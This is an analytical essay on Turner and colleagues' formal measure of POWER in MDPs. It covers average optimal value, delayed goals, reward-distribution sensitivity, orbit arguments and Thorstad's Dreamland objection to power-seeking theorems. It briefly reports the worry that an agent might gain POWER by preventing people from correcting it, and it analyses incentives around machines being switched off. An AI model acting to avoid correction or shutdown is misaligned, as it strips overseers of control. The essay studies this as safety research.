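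An agent reaches the limit if it can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there. The hall and its two rooms make three states, so the limit is 3/4. The hall's POWER is only 2/3 because an agent in it has to leave and can't come back. If the agent could also stay in the hall, the hall's POWER would be 3/4.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the only possible goals are being in the left room and being in the right room, and they are equally likely. Each gives a reward of 1 in its own room and 0 elsewhere. Under either goal, an agent in the hall can get 1 at every step from the next one onwards, so its POWER is 1, the upper limit. The agent can't stay in the hall, but this doesn't lower its POWER because neither goal gives any reward for being there.

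The upper limit is often far above a state's actual POWER because it includes every state in the environment, even those the agent can't reach. For the prisoner, the limit is 3/4 but POWER is only 1/2. The 2019 version gives a tighter limit for IID rewards, which counts the states the agent can reach in exactly one step, exactly two steps and so on. For each step it takes the expected maximum of that many rewards, then adds the results with weights 1−γ, (1−γ)γ and so on. At the base, the agent can reach two states at every step, so the tighter limit is 2/3. The base's POWER at γ = 0.9 is only 0.588, because the agent could be at the neighbour at any given step but not at two steps in a row.

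### When an action seeks POWER

So far POWER is a property of states. Turner and colleagues extend it to actions by looking at where each action leads. In state s, action a seeks more POWER than action b if

E[ POWER of the next state after a ] ≥ E[ POWER of the next state after b ]

Suppose a junction has three exits, to the dead end, the base and the state with two places to stay. At γ = 0.9, these states have POWER of 0.5, 0.588 and 0.667, respectively. Walking to the base seeks more POWER than walking to the dead end, but less than walking to the state with two places to stay. An action is therefore POWER-seeking only in comparison with another. A fourth exit that led to either the dead end or the state with two places to stay, each with probability one half, would have an expected POWER of 0.583, so walking to the base would seek slightly more POWER than taking that exit.

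The definition compares actions with each other, not the agent's POWER before and after an action. In the hall, both doors lead to a room with POWER of 1/2, so the agent's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 through either door. Because the definition uses "at least as great" (≥), choosing either door counts as seeking more POWER than choosing the other. We need a strict inequality to exclude such ties.

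The word "seeks" also suggests a motive that the definition doesn't require. A walker who takes a wrong turn at the junction and ends up with two places to stay has taken the most POWER-seeking action available, even if they had no interest in power. An action also doesn't have to be useful to seek POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the action that seeks more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals, and the alternative is optimal for the rest.

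### How the definition changed

The 2019 version defined POWER more narrowly. Its formula was

POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × ( average optimal value − expected reward of one state )

Rewards had to be IID, between 0 and 1, and drawn from a continuous distribution. Transitions had to be deterministic, meaning each action always led to the same next state. With IID rewards, every state has the same expected reward, so this formula gives the same result as the later one.

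These rules exclude several of the examples above. The comfortable waiting room has a different expected reward from the other states, so the rewards are not identically distributed. In the example with two goals, the rewards are not independent, because a reward of 1 in the left room rules out a reward in the right room. A slippery floor breaks the rules by making the transitions random. Tossing a fair coin in each state to choose a reward of 0 or 1 would also break them, because that distribution is not continuous.

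Turner and colleagues explained in 2019 that they had kept the IID assumption because they could prove little of interest without it, since a distribution could be chosen to favour any part of an environment. They therefore needed the assumption for their theorems about which actions tend to be optimal. Defining power as average ability doesn't require it, and neither does the formula once each state's own reward is subtracted.

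The later version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also a chapter of Turner's dissertation, allows random transitions and any distribution of bounded rewards. States can have different expected rewards, and the rewards can depend on one another. This makes the definition much more useful for describing realistic goals. For instance, someone who wants to be warm will value every heated room in a building, so the rewards for those rooms should rise and fall together.

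The wider definition also allows a reward distribution with only one goal, even though Turner and colleagues describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. This brings back the problem of judging power by a single goal. If that goal is to be in the left room, the prisoner there has as much POWER as the person in the hall.

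## What the average means: the value of a position before the goal is known

For an agent that must take up a position now and will learn its goal later, average optimal value is the expected value of being in that position. The average is of little use to an agent that already knows its goal. Economists had already studied choices made before the goal is known, under the name "preference for flexibility".

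### Choosing a menu before knowing one's taste

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one item from it later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain his theory with the example of a diner who must choose the menu now for a dinner several months away.

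Suppose there are two dishes, a and b. On the night, the diner's taste is equally likely to be (1, 0), which means that a is worth 1 to her and b is worth nothing, or (0, 1). The menu {a, b} is worth 1, because she will order whichever dish she turns out to like. The menu {a} is worth 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1/2, and the same goes for {b}. In general,

V(menu) = Σ over tastes of ( probability of the taste × value of the best item on the menu for that taste )

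A diner who already knows she will want *a* gains nothing from having *b* on the menu. So a diner who strictly prefers the menu {*a*, *b*} to both {*a*} and {*b*} must be unsure what she will want.

Kreps inferred tastes from choices among menus. His first axiom is that the person can rank all the menus consistently, and his second is that adding an item never makes a menu worse. The third is that if an item adds nothing to a menu, it still adds nothing when other items are added. For example, if soup doesn't improve a menu of steak and fish, it can't improve a menu of steak, fish and salad. Kreps proved that anyone whose rankings satisfy these axioms chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued menus by the formula above. The second axiom excludes a dieter who would rather not have cake on the menu, and Dekel and colleagues drop it for most of their analysis.

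The formula for average optimal value has the same form. Turner and colleagues also write it as

V*_D(s,γ) = E[ max over visit distributions f available from s of f·R ], with R drawn from D

where f·R is the sum over states of discounted visits times reward. The state is the menu, the visit distributions are the dishes and the reward function is the taste.

In both formulas, the maximum is inside the average, so the agent learns the goal before it chooses. In the hall with two locking doors and uniform IID rewards, an agent that learns its goal before choosing a door can expect a reward of 2/3 per step from then on, compared with 1/2 through either door if it has to choose first. The hall's advantage over a locked room, 1/6 per step, is therefore the value of learning the goal before choosing.

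### Why menu choices don't reveal the probabilities

Kreps's theorem doesn't determine how likely each taste is. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, gives a short proof. Dividing the probability of a taste by any factor and multiplying all its values by the same factor leaves their product unchanged. Suppose a second diner has an 80% chance of liking a, which would then be worth 0.625 to her, and a 20% chance of liking b, which would then be worth 2.5. Each dish alone is still worth 1/2 (0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5) and the full menu is still worth 1, so she would make the same choices between menus as the first diner.

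The list of tastes isn't unique either. Dekel and colleagues imagine a diner who simply prefers longer menus, where there are three possible dishes. She might have three equally likely tastes, each of which scores a different dish 2 and the other two dishes 1. The best available scores under the three tastes then add up to 4 for a menu of one dish, 5 for two dishes and 6 for all three. Or she might have three equally likely tastes that score the dishes 2, 1 and 0, with every dish coming first once, second once and last once. The totals are then 3, 5 and 6, which rank the menus in the same order.

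Dekel and colleagues make the list of tastes essentially unique by letting menus include lotteries, such as an even chance of fish or steak. Sadowski points out that this still doesn't determine the probabilities, which require further evidence. His example is a retailer who signs a contract before she knows how high demand will be. Her choice of contract can reveal her probabilities if the contract can offer different order quantities depending on a public index of consumer confidence, and if confidence affects how likely high demand is. Ahn and Sarver (2013) also use what people later choose from the menu.

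Kreps's theorem therefore supports the form of average optimal value but can't supply the reward distribution. Anyone who uses the definition has to decide separately how likely each goal is and how large its rewards are.

### An agent that learns its objective later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, apply the idea of a delayed goal to MDPs. Their model has a human, who knows the true reward function, and an assistant, which doesn't. Both can see the state of the world and know the probability distribution D from which the reward function is drawn. At some step t, which may be random, the human tells the assistant the whole reward function. Until then, the assistant can't learn more about the reward function or affect when the human reveals it.

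Their examples include an Uber driver without a passenger, who can wait within easy reach of many likely customers, and an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

Once the assistant knows the goal, it should follow the best policy for it. The open question is what to do before then. Theorem 2.7 in the paper gives the expected value of following a policy π until step t and the best policy afterwards. Let R̄(s) be the average reward of state s over all the goals in D. After multiplication by 1−γ, which puts it on the same scale as the rewards, the expected value is

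(1−γ) × E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(s_t) ] + E[ γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t,γ) ]

The first term is the average reward the assistant collects up to and including step t. The second is its POWER in the state where it learns the goal, discounted for the delay.

For a given t and goal R, the assistant collects R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … through step t−1. From step t on, it acts optimally, which adds γᵗ × V*_R(s_t).

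Next, we average over the goals. The assistant doesn't know R before step t, so its path until then can't depend on R. Each early reward R(sᵢ) therefore averages to R̄(sᵢ), and V*_R(s_t) averages to the average optimal value of s_t.

Finally, rearranging the definition of POWER gives

V*_D(s,γ) = R̄(s) + (γ/(1−γ)) × POWER(s,γ)

Multiplying this by (1−γ)γᵗ gives two terms. The first, (1−γ)γᵗR̄(s_t), becomes the last term in the sum of early rewards. The second is γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t,γ). If t is random, averaging over its possible values completes the proof.

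This gives a second reason for the two corrections in POWER. When the assistant learns its goal at step t, it is already in s_t and can't change that step's reward, so that reward is counted with the earlier ones. The rescaling makes the whole expression a weighted average, in which the rewards up to step t have a total weight of 1−γ^(t+1) and POWER has the rest.

### Waiting on a ledge

A two-state example shows how the two terms compete. An agent on a ledge can stay or jump down into a valley, from which it can't climb back. There are two equally likely goals. One gives a reward of 1 on the ledge and the other gives 0, and both give 0.6 in the valley. The average reward is therefore 0.5 on the ledge and 0.6 in the valley.

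If the agent learns its goal on the ledge, it can stay if it has the first goal, for a reward of 1, or jump if it has the second, for a reward of 0.6. The ledge's POWER is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, and the valley's is 0.6. The ledge has more POWER than the valley but a lower average reward.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent will learn its goal at step 1. If it waits on the ledge, the average rewards contribute 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.095 and POWER contributes 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, for a total of 0.743. If it jumps at once, they contribute 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.104 and 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486, for a total of 0.59.

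| Step at which the agent learns its goal | Weight on POWER | Value of waiting on the ledge | Value of jumping at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.743 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.659 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.594 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.282 | 0.585 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.109 | 0.533 | 0.59 |

Waiting is better as long as the agent learns its goal by step 10. If it learns later, it would spend too long on the ledge for the choice to be worth the wait. If it never learned its goal, it should go where the average reward is highest.

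Turner and colleagues also prove that if every state has the same average reward, as with IID rewards, only the POWER term can differ between policies. The best policy before the goal is revealed is then the one that maximizes expected discounted POWER at that moment.

The agent may not know when the news will come. If it has the same chance p of learning its goal at every step, it can treat the problem as an ordinary MDP in which each state's reward is

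R′(s) = (1−p) × R̄(s) + p × V*_D(s,γ)

and the discount rate is (1−p)γ. On the ledge, average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7, and in the valley it is 6. The ledge has the higher R′ if p is above 1/18, so the agent should wait if it expects the news within 18 steps on average. This is longer than the 10 steps for a fixed date because discounting makes the gain from early news larger than the loss from late news.

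### From delayed goals back to side effects

The model grew out of work on side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had already given an agent a first task followed by an unknown second task in the same environment. If the agent breaks a vase during the first task, it can't put flowers in it during the second. They assumed every state was equally likely to be the goal of the second task. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of their result for a constant p.

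An agent that values its own future options can also take options away from others. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent takes away the food a person is eating because some future task might need it. They prevent this by giving the agent no extra credit for tasks that would have become impossible under a default policy, such as doing nothing. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent might gain POWER by preventing people from correcting it. Their theorem doesn't cover this danger because it assumes the assistant can't influence when it learns the true goal.

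One experiment tested whether the attainable utility penalty from the earlier gridworlds helps an agent that will receive a new goal. In two of the environments, agents acted for 10 steps and then received one of 1,000 random reward functions. In the crate environment, the agent with the penalty scored higher than an ordinary agent for 780 of the 1,000. In the environment with a pacing person, it did so for only 493, and the median difference was slightly negative, so the penalty made little difference there for a typical goal.

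The theorem doesn't justify the penalty in its original form. With a constant p, the assistant's objective is equivalent to average reward minus p/(1−p) times its loss of average optimal value compared with a default policy. The loss term resembles the penalty, with p/(1−p) in place of λ, but it rewards a gain in average ability, whereas the penalty applies to any change. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing method as a solution to their problem.

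An earlier version in Turner's dissertation also reverses the effect of delay. As p approaches 0, p/(1−p) shrinks to 0, so the penalty should be less severe when correction will come later. The dissertation says instead that p/(1−p) grows without limit and that the penalty should be more severe. In the ledge example too, the later the agent expects to learn its goal, the less it should give up to keep its options open.

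### Whose uncertainty?

An agent that maximizes expected reward but does not yet know its goal should value a position by its mean optimal value across possible goals, since a low value for one goal matters in proportion to how likely that goal is. The reward distribution then represents someone's credence (degree of belief) about which goal will turn out to be the true one, so one can criticize it as a bad forecast. For example, a restaurant whose customers are nearly all vegetarian would be foolish to prepare as if every order were equally likely.

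The restaurant's POWER then depends on beliefs as well as on its kitchen, so two managers who expect different customers will assign different POWER to the same kitchen and stock. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution is hard to specify in practice. Sadowski's rescaling causes a further difficulty. Doubling a goal's rewards has the same effect on the comparison of positions as doubling the goal's probability relative to the others, so the distribution is a credence only if something else fixes the size of the rewards.

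This reading doesn't fit an agent that already has a fixed goal and knows what serves it. If the person in the hall knows they want to be in the left room and will never want anything else, they put all their credence on one goal, and the problem of judging power by a single goal returns.

An agent with a fixed purpose can still be uncertain about its reward function. Someone who only wants money may not know which room contains it. If they will find out before they have to choose a door, they are in the same position as an agent that will learn its goal later, and the distribution describes their beliefs about where the money is. The reading therefore also applies to many agents whose purposes never change, but not to an agent that already knows where the money is.

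In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues interpret such cases differently. The agent may have a definite goal that an observer doesn't know, and the distribution then represents the observer's beliefs about that goal. Average optimal value becomes the observer's expectation of how well the agent could do for its actual goal. They add that their results also hold when everyone knows the goal.

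The observer's version has a problem, because the agent's POWER can change when only the observer has learned something. Suppose a general at a crossroads could march on any of three cities, and a spy learns from his orders that he will march on the northern one. The spy's distribution now contains a single goal, so the roads to the other two cities no longer add to the general's POWER. But the general can still take those roads, so he has as much power as he had before the spy read the orders.

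To count the general's unused roads toward his power, we have to ask what he could achieve if he had other goals, whether or not anyone thinks he might have them. This fits the idea of power as an ability that need not be used. But we can't then use his beliefs or the spy's to decide how much weight to give each of those goals.

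## How the choice of goals to average over changes the verdict

POWER is defined relative to a reward distribution, so changing the distribution can reverse which of two states has more POWER, even if the environment stays the same.

The extreme case is a distribution with only one goal. Take the junction with exits to a dead end, to the base with its neighbour, and to the state with two places to stay, and suppose no path leads back to the junction. Each of the six states in this environment has a goal that gives a reward of 1 for being there and 0 for being anywhere else. The table shows POWER at γ = 0.9 when the distribution contains just one of these goals.

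| The only goal is to be in | POWER of dead end | POWER of base | POWER of state with two places to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dead end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The base | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The base's neighbour | 0 | 0.526 | 0 |
| The first place to stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The second place to stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the dead end represents a machine that people have switched off, the top row describes a distribution in which the only goal is to be switched off. The switched-off machine then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. Turner and colleagues point this out and ask in what sense the dead end could still have less POWER than the other states.

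### How much the goals have to change

A less extreme distribution might give only some extra weight to one goal. Turner proves in his dissertation that POWER under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of POWER under each. Suppose a share θ of all goals are to be switched off, and the rest have uniform IID rewards. The POWER of the dead end, where the machine is switched off, is then θ × 1 + (1−θ) × 1/2, and that of the state with two places to stay is (1−θ) × 2/3. These are equal at θ = 1/7, and above that share the switched-off machine has more POWER than a machine with two places to stay. It has more POWER than the base at γ = 0.9 once θ exceeds about 8%.

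Smaller changes to the distribution over goals may not change which state has more POWER. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Turner shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1, a state's POWER can't change by more than this distance. Under uniform IID rewards, the dead end's POWER is 1/6 below that of the state with two places to stay. In the worst case, the dead end's POWER rises by the full distance and the other state's falls by the same amount, so their order can't flip if less than 1/12 of the probability moves.

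A similar bound applies when the goals' rewards shift slightly. Such shifts affect POWER less than they affect which action is best. Suppose the only goal gives a reward of 0.001 for staying put. If it instead gives 0.001 for being next door, the best action switches from staying to moving, but no state's POWER changes by more than 0.002.

These bounds are useful to people who nearly agree about which goals to count, but not to someone who has no idea which to choose.

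### Easy goals and rare ones

IID rewards treat every state alike, but the choice of the distribution they are drawn from can by itself reverse which of two positions counts as more powerful.

Suppose an agent at a fork can walk into either of two rooms, which lock behind it. An agent that goes through a turnstile instead has an even chance of ending up in a single locked room or in a hall where it can choose among four rooms that also lock behind it. We take the limit as γ approaches 1, so that only the reward in the final room matters.

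With uniform rewards, the best of two rooms is worth 2/3 on average and the best of four is worth 4/5. So the fork's POWER is 0.667, and the turnstile's is 1/2 × 4/5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.65.

Now suppose that each room independently has a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. An agent with k rooms to choose from gets nothing only if all k have a reward of 0, which has probability 0.9^k. The fork's POWER is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The turnstile's POWER is 1/2 × (1 − 0.9⁴) + 1/2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.222, so the turnstile now has more.

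| Reward in each room | One room | Two rooms (the fork) | Four rooms | The turnstile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.9, else 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| 1 with probability 0.5, else 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.938 | 0.719 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 1 with probability 0.1, else 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.344 | 0.222 |
| 1 with probability 0.01, else 0 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0394 | 0.0247 |

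When a room rarely satisfies a goal, two rooms are unlikely to satisfy the same goal, so each extra room adds almost as much as the one before. POWER is then nearly proportional to the number of rooms, and the turnstile comes out ahead because it leads to 2.5 rooms on average and the fork leads to 2. When a room usually satisfies a goal, the third and fourth rooms add almost nothing, so the fork comes out ahead because the turnstile may lead to only one room. Similarly, a collector looking for one rare stamp does better with a chance of reaching four shops than with a guarantee of reaching two, while the reverse is true for someone who needs a pint of milk.

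With rewards of 0 or 1, we can find where the order changes. Let q be the probability that a room is worthless. The fork's lead over the turnstile is

(1 − q²) − 1/2 × (1 − q⁴) − 1/2 × (1 − q) = 1/2 × q(1 − q)(1 − q − q²)

This is positive when q + q² is less than 1, or when q is below about 0.618. The fork therefore has more POWER if a room satisfies more than about 38% of goals, and the turnstile has more if a room satisfies fewer. The size of the rewards doesn't affect which has more, since rewards of 10 instead of 1 would multiply both numbers by 10.

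Turner and colleagues describe the uniform distribution as the maximum-entropy one, which roughly means that using it involves assuming the least. Using it still means assuming that a typical state goes halfway towards satisfying a typical goal. That is a substantial assumption in an environment where most goals are hard to satisfy, and it determines how the fork and the turnstile compare.

### Counting relabelings

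Turner and colleagues respond to this sensitivity by comparing two states across a family of related distributions. A relabeling changes which state gets which reward. For example, it might swap a goal's rewards for the dead end and the base. Applying the same relabeling to every goal in a distribution produces a new distribution. The orbit of D is the set of all distributions that relabeling can produce from D, including D itself. If D contains only the goal of being in the dead end, its orbit consists of the six distributions in the table at the start of this section.

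State s has at least as much POWER as state s′ "for most distributions" if, for every bounded distribution D,

number of D′ in the orbit of D with POWER_D′(s,γ) > POWER_D′(s′,γ)

≥ number of D′ in the orbit of D with POWER_D′(s,γ) < POWER_D′(s′,γ)

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. In the orbit of six, the state with two places to stay beats the dead end by two votes to one, with three ties. To have "at least as much for most", a state only needs at least as many votes as the other state. The base and the state with two places to stay get two votes each, so the relation holds in both directions for this orbit. Other orbits favor the state with two places to stay, which has strictly more POWER under uniform IID rewards, so the relation holds in only one direction overall.

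The proof works by swapping labels. Suppose that a goal gives a reward of 0.9 for the dead end, 0.3 for the first place to stay and 0.5 for the second. An agent in the dead end gets 0.9, while an agent in the other state can get at most 0.5. If we swap the rewards of the dead end and the first place to stay, the dead end gives 0.3 and the other state gives up to 0.9. The swap reverses the order whenever the dead end is ahead, because it makes the dead end's higher reward available from the other state and gives the dead end a lower reward that was already available there. Every distribution that favours the dead end therefore has a partner that favours the other state, and no two of them share a partner, so the distributions that favour the dead end can never outnumber those that favour the other state.

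More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over goals if the list of visit distributions from s contains a copy of the list from s′, where a copy is the same list with the labels of some pairs of states swapped. The lists can omit any visit distribution that is never the single best for any goal.

A distribution with IID rewards is the only member of its orbit, because swapping two states' rewards doesn't change the distribution. A claim that holds for most distributions in every orbit must therefore hold for every IID distribution. The fork has more POWER when rewards are uniform, and the turnstile has more when they are rare, so neither has more POWER for most distributions in every orbit.

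The relation also compares only two states at a time. Turner and colleagues warn that the distributions that rank the dead end below the base may differ from those that rank the base below the state with two places to stay. Of the six distributions in the orbit, only three fit the full ranking, and one of those fits only because all three states have a POWER of 0.

The original relation doesn't measure how lopsided a vote is. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) adds a version that requires at least n times as many votes on one side as on the other. In its example, Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders and a fruit does in the other four, so survival gets twice as many votes as death.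 This example counts votes for the best outcome, but the same method applies to POWER.

### Is that what "most" means?

The orbit relation defines "most reward distributions" by comparing each distribution only with its own relabelings, all weighted equally. A reader will probably take the phrase to mean that a distribution picked at random from some broad, uninformative range would have a better than even chance of satisfying the claim. One could also object that equal weighting comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a position with more states ahead of it will have more relabelings that favor it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that equal weighting is a choice, and that some members of an orbit may be more likely to come up in practice.

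To use "most" in the everyday sense, one would need a prior over distributions, meaning a probability distribution over the ways of assigning probabilities to goals. The set of distributions under which one state has more POWER than another is measurable, so a prior could assign it a probability. But there is no uniform prior. On a line segment, a uniform prior gives each half a probability of 1/2. In a square, each quarter gets 1/4, and in a cube, each eighth gets 1/8. The space of reward distributions has infinitely many dimensions, so as one halved it in more and more directions, the probability of each piece would shrink to zero.

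A simple way to choose a distribution over goals at random is to draw one reward function from the uniform distribution and give it all the probability. This prior covers only distributions with a single goal, and its results depend on the distribution we draw from. If we draw rewards uniformly, the fork has more POWER than the turnstile in 55% of draws. If each reward is instead 1 with probability 0.1, the turnstile has more in 33% of draws and the fork in 18%, while the rest are ties.

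Another attempt uses a Dirichlet process, a standard way to generate random distributions scattered around a centre. But someone has to choose the centre, which is also the average of the random distributions. Each random distribution also puts all its probability on a list of separate goals, so none is spread smoothly like the uniform distribution.

Choosing a prior over reward distributions doesn't avoid the problem of deciding which goals to count, because the prior also determines how much each goal counts. POWER under a mixture of distributions is the average of POWER under its parts, so averaging POWER over any prior gives the same result as using a single reward distribution, the average of all the distributions in the prior.

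A better reply does not depend on a particular prior. Every distribution belongs to exactly one orbit. If s has at least as much POWER as s′ for at least half of the distributions in every orbit, then the same inequality holds with probability at least one half under any prior that treats relabelings as equally likely. Anyone who accepts that condition on the prior can therefore also read the claim about orbits as a claim about "most" distributions in the everyday sense.

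The word "most" is unnecessary for regular distributions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* calls a distribution over utility functions "regular" if every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. For rewards, this means that relabeling the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so a regular distribution is the only member of its orbit. If s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions in the sense of Turner and colleagues, it therefore has at least as much under every regular one. IID distributions are regular, and so is the distribution that picks one of the six states at random and rewards only that state. Under that distribution, a state's POWER is the average of its column in the first table: 0.167 for the dead end, 0.254 for the base and 0.333 for the state with two places to stay.

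The objection is right that "most" is a misleading word for the orbit relation. The underlying result holds up well when stated for regular distributions, but that version explicitly assumes that a goal is as likely as any rearrangement of it. A distribution that favours goals with short descriptions would violate this assumption, since "be switched off" takes fewer words than a goal with a different reward for each of a million states. Turner and colleagues also note that the designers of AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary relabeling of it isn't equally likely.

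In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends this point with an example in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers produces a person who would rather rob her, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have become that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more ways of reassigning his values among the options would favour a crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one.

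Thorstad's example is a good argument against using relabelings to predict what an agent will want. It is a weaker argument against a definition of ability, because Thorstad is able to rob the old lady even if nothing could have made him want to. Such a definition still needs a weight for the ability to rob people relative to the ability to help them, and the example gives no reason to weight them equally.

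### How many states is a locked room?

Treating all states alike also requires a list of states, and whoever builds the model decides how finely to divide the world. Suppose people are about to switch a machine off and it cannot prevent this. A simple model has one terminal state, "off", so the machine's POWER is 1/2 with uniform IID rewards. A more detailed model includes the position of the machine's arm. If the machine can choose among n resting positions, it is like an agent in a hall with n doors, so its POWER is n/(n+1).

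With three positions, the doomed machine has more POWER than a person in a hall with two doors, and with 99 its POWER is 0.99. The machine is the same however detailed the model is. The number of positions matters only because the machine can choose among them. If its arm dropped at random, its POWER would stay at 1/2 no matter how many positions the model included.

Thorstad turns this into a challenge he calls the Dreamland Problem. He starts from an environment in which an agent can enter one of two small groups of states or shut down for good, and replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. These states represent harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in either of the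 other groups. Under the theorems of Turner and colleagues, entering Dreamland should then tend to be optimal. The agent would also have more POWER there for most distributions.

Thorstad argues that both possible responses have drawbacks. One is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. Then the danger the theorems seem to reveal is easy to remove, because people could build a Dreamland and teach their machines about it. The other is that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but says it gives up the style of argument behind the theorems. If a thousand ways of counting sheep are worth no more than one shutdown state, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that a model represents it as one state.

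Thorstad's target is the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. For the definition of POWER, the second response is much less costly, because the definition allows rewards to depend on one another. States that are alike for most purposes should get similar rewards under most goals. Suppose that each Dreamland state's reward is 0.9 times a number that all of them share plus 0.1 times a number of its own, with every number uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that can move freely among n such states, and stay in any of them, has a POWER of

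0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × n/(n+1)

The POWER in Dreamland is always below 0.55, however large Dreamland becomes. A state with two independent places to stay still has a POWER of 0.667. If all the states in Dreamland had the same reward as each other under each goal, the POWER there would be 1/2, as for a single dead end.

So POWER can give the intuitive answer, but only after somebody has judged which states are alike, and that depends on what people might want from the states, not just on how the environment is laid out. If the two places to stay are instead as similar to each other as the states in Dreamland are, the same formula with n = 2 gives them a POWER of only 0.517, which is lower than the 0.549 for a Dreamland with 99 states.

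Correlated rewards don't fix the comparison across orbits either. Imagine an environment with five states: three in a Dreamland, and a separate pair where an agent can stay. The Dreamland states always share one reward, while the other two have independent rewards, and every reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Under this distribution, the pair has a POWER of 2/3 and Dreamland has 1/2. But a relabeling can give the shared reward to any of the ten possible sets of three states.

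| States with the shared reward | Number of relabeled distributions | POWER in Dreamland | POWER in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in Dreamland | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two in Dreamland, one in the pair | 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One in Dreamland, both in the pair | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Of the ten distributions, three favor Dreamland, one favors the pair, and six are ties. The one that favors the pair is also the only one that respects the similarity of the Dreamland states. In each of the other nine, at least one way of counting sheep has the same reward as a place outside Dreamland, while another way of counting sheep has an unrelated reward. Anyone who answers Thorstad by saying that similar states deserve similar rewards therefore has a reason to reject those nine distributions. They can keep POWER as a measure, but they can't also claim that its ranking holds for most distributions in the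 orbit sense.

### Goals about features and histories

If goals depend only on certain features of the states, states that share those features get the same reward. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. If each possible game screen can have its own reward, far more goals lead to leaving the first room than to staying in it, because far more screens are possible outside it than inside. They also consider a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item the player is carrying, so two screens with the same items always have the same reward. Relabeling this reward only exchanges the values of the four kinds of item, so there are at most 24 relabelings, however many screens the game can show.

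Defining goals over features stops the machine that is about to be switched off from gaining POWER when a modeller describes its arm in more detail. If goals depend only on whether the machine is on or off, all n resting positions have the same reward and its POWER is 1/2. But the modeller still has to choose the features, and adding "position of the arm" with an independent reward for each position would make the n positions count as separate options again.

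Rewards can also depend on the agent's whole history. Turner and Tadepalli allow outcomes to be sequences of events as well as single states, so a goal can include things that a reward for each state can't express, such as visiting the left room only after waiting in the hall. But if every possible history gets its own IID reward, differences in POWER can disappear. The prisoner in the locked left room still has two actions, left and right, even though neither does anything. After ten steps, the prisoner and the person in the hall could each have produced any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of actions. If every state has the same number of actions, the histories branch in the same way from every state, so every state has the same POWER.

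The verdict is correct under those goals, though it sounds strange. A prisoner can tap any rhythm on the cell wall, and if the exact rhythm mattered as much as getting out, being locked up would not be much of a handicap. We think of prisoners as powerless because hardly anything people want depends on tapping a particular rhythm.

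## How the discount rate changes the verdict

Changing the discount rate γ can reverse which of two positions has more POWER, even with a fixed reward distribution. POWER depends mostly on what the agent can do next when γ is low, and on where the agent can end up when γ is high.

### The next step and the long run

As γ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the next step, and POWER becomes the expected best reward one step ahead:

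POWER(s,0) = E over R of ( max over actions a of E[ R(s′) ] )

With uniform IID rewards, an agent that can choose among k next states has a POWER of k/(k+1), regardless of which states it can reach afterward.

As γ approaches 1, no single step has any noticeable weight, and POWER becomes the expected best long-run average reward:

POWER(s,1) = E over R of ( max over d of d·R )

Here each d lists the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state under some policy. Turner and colleagues call these lists recurrent state distributions. If an agent walks for a thousand steps and then locks itself in a room, its list has a 1 for that room and a 0 for every other state.

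They prove that POWER is continuous in γ from 0 to 1, including both ends. There is a constant K such that changing γ by any amount changes POWER by at most K times that amount. For a fixed goal and policy, the weighted average of future rewards changes smoothly with γ. The best policy may switch abruptly at some γ, but the old and new policies have the same value at that point, so the best achievable value has a kink there but no jump. Averaging over goals doesn't create any jumps.

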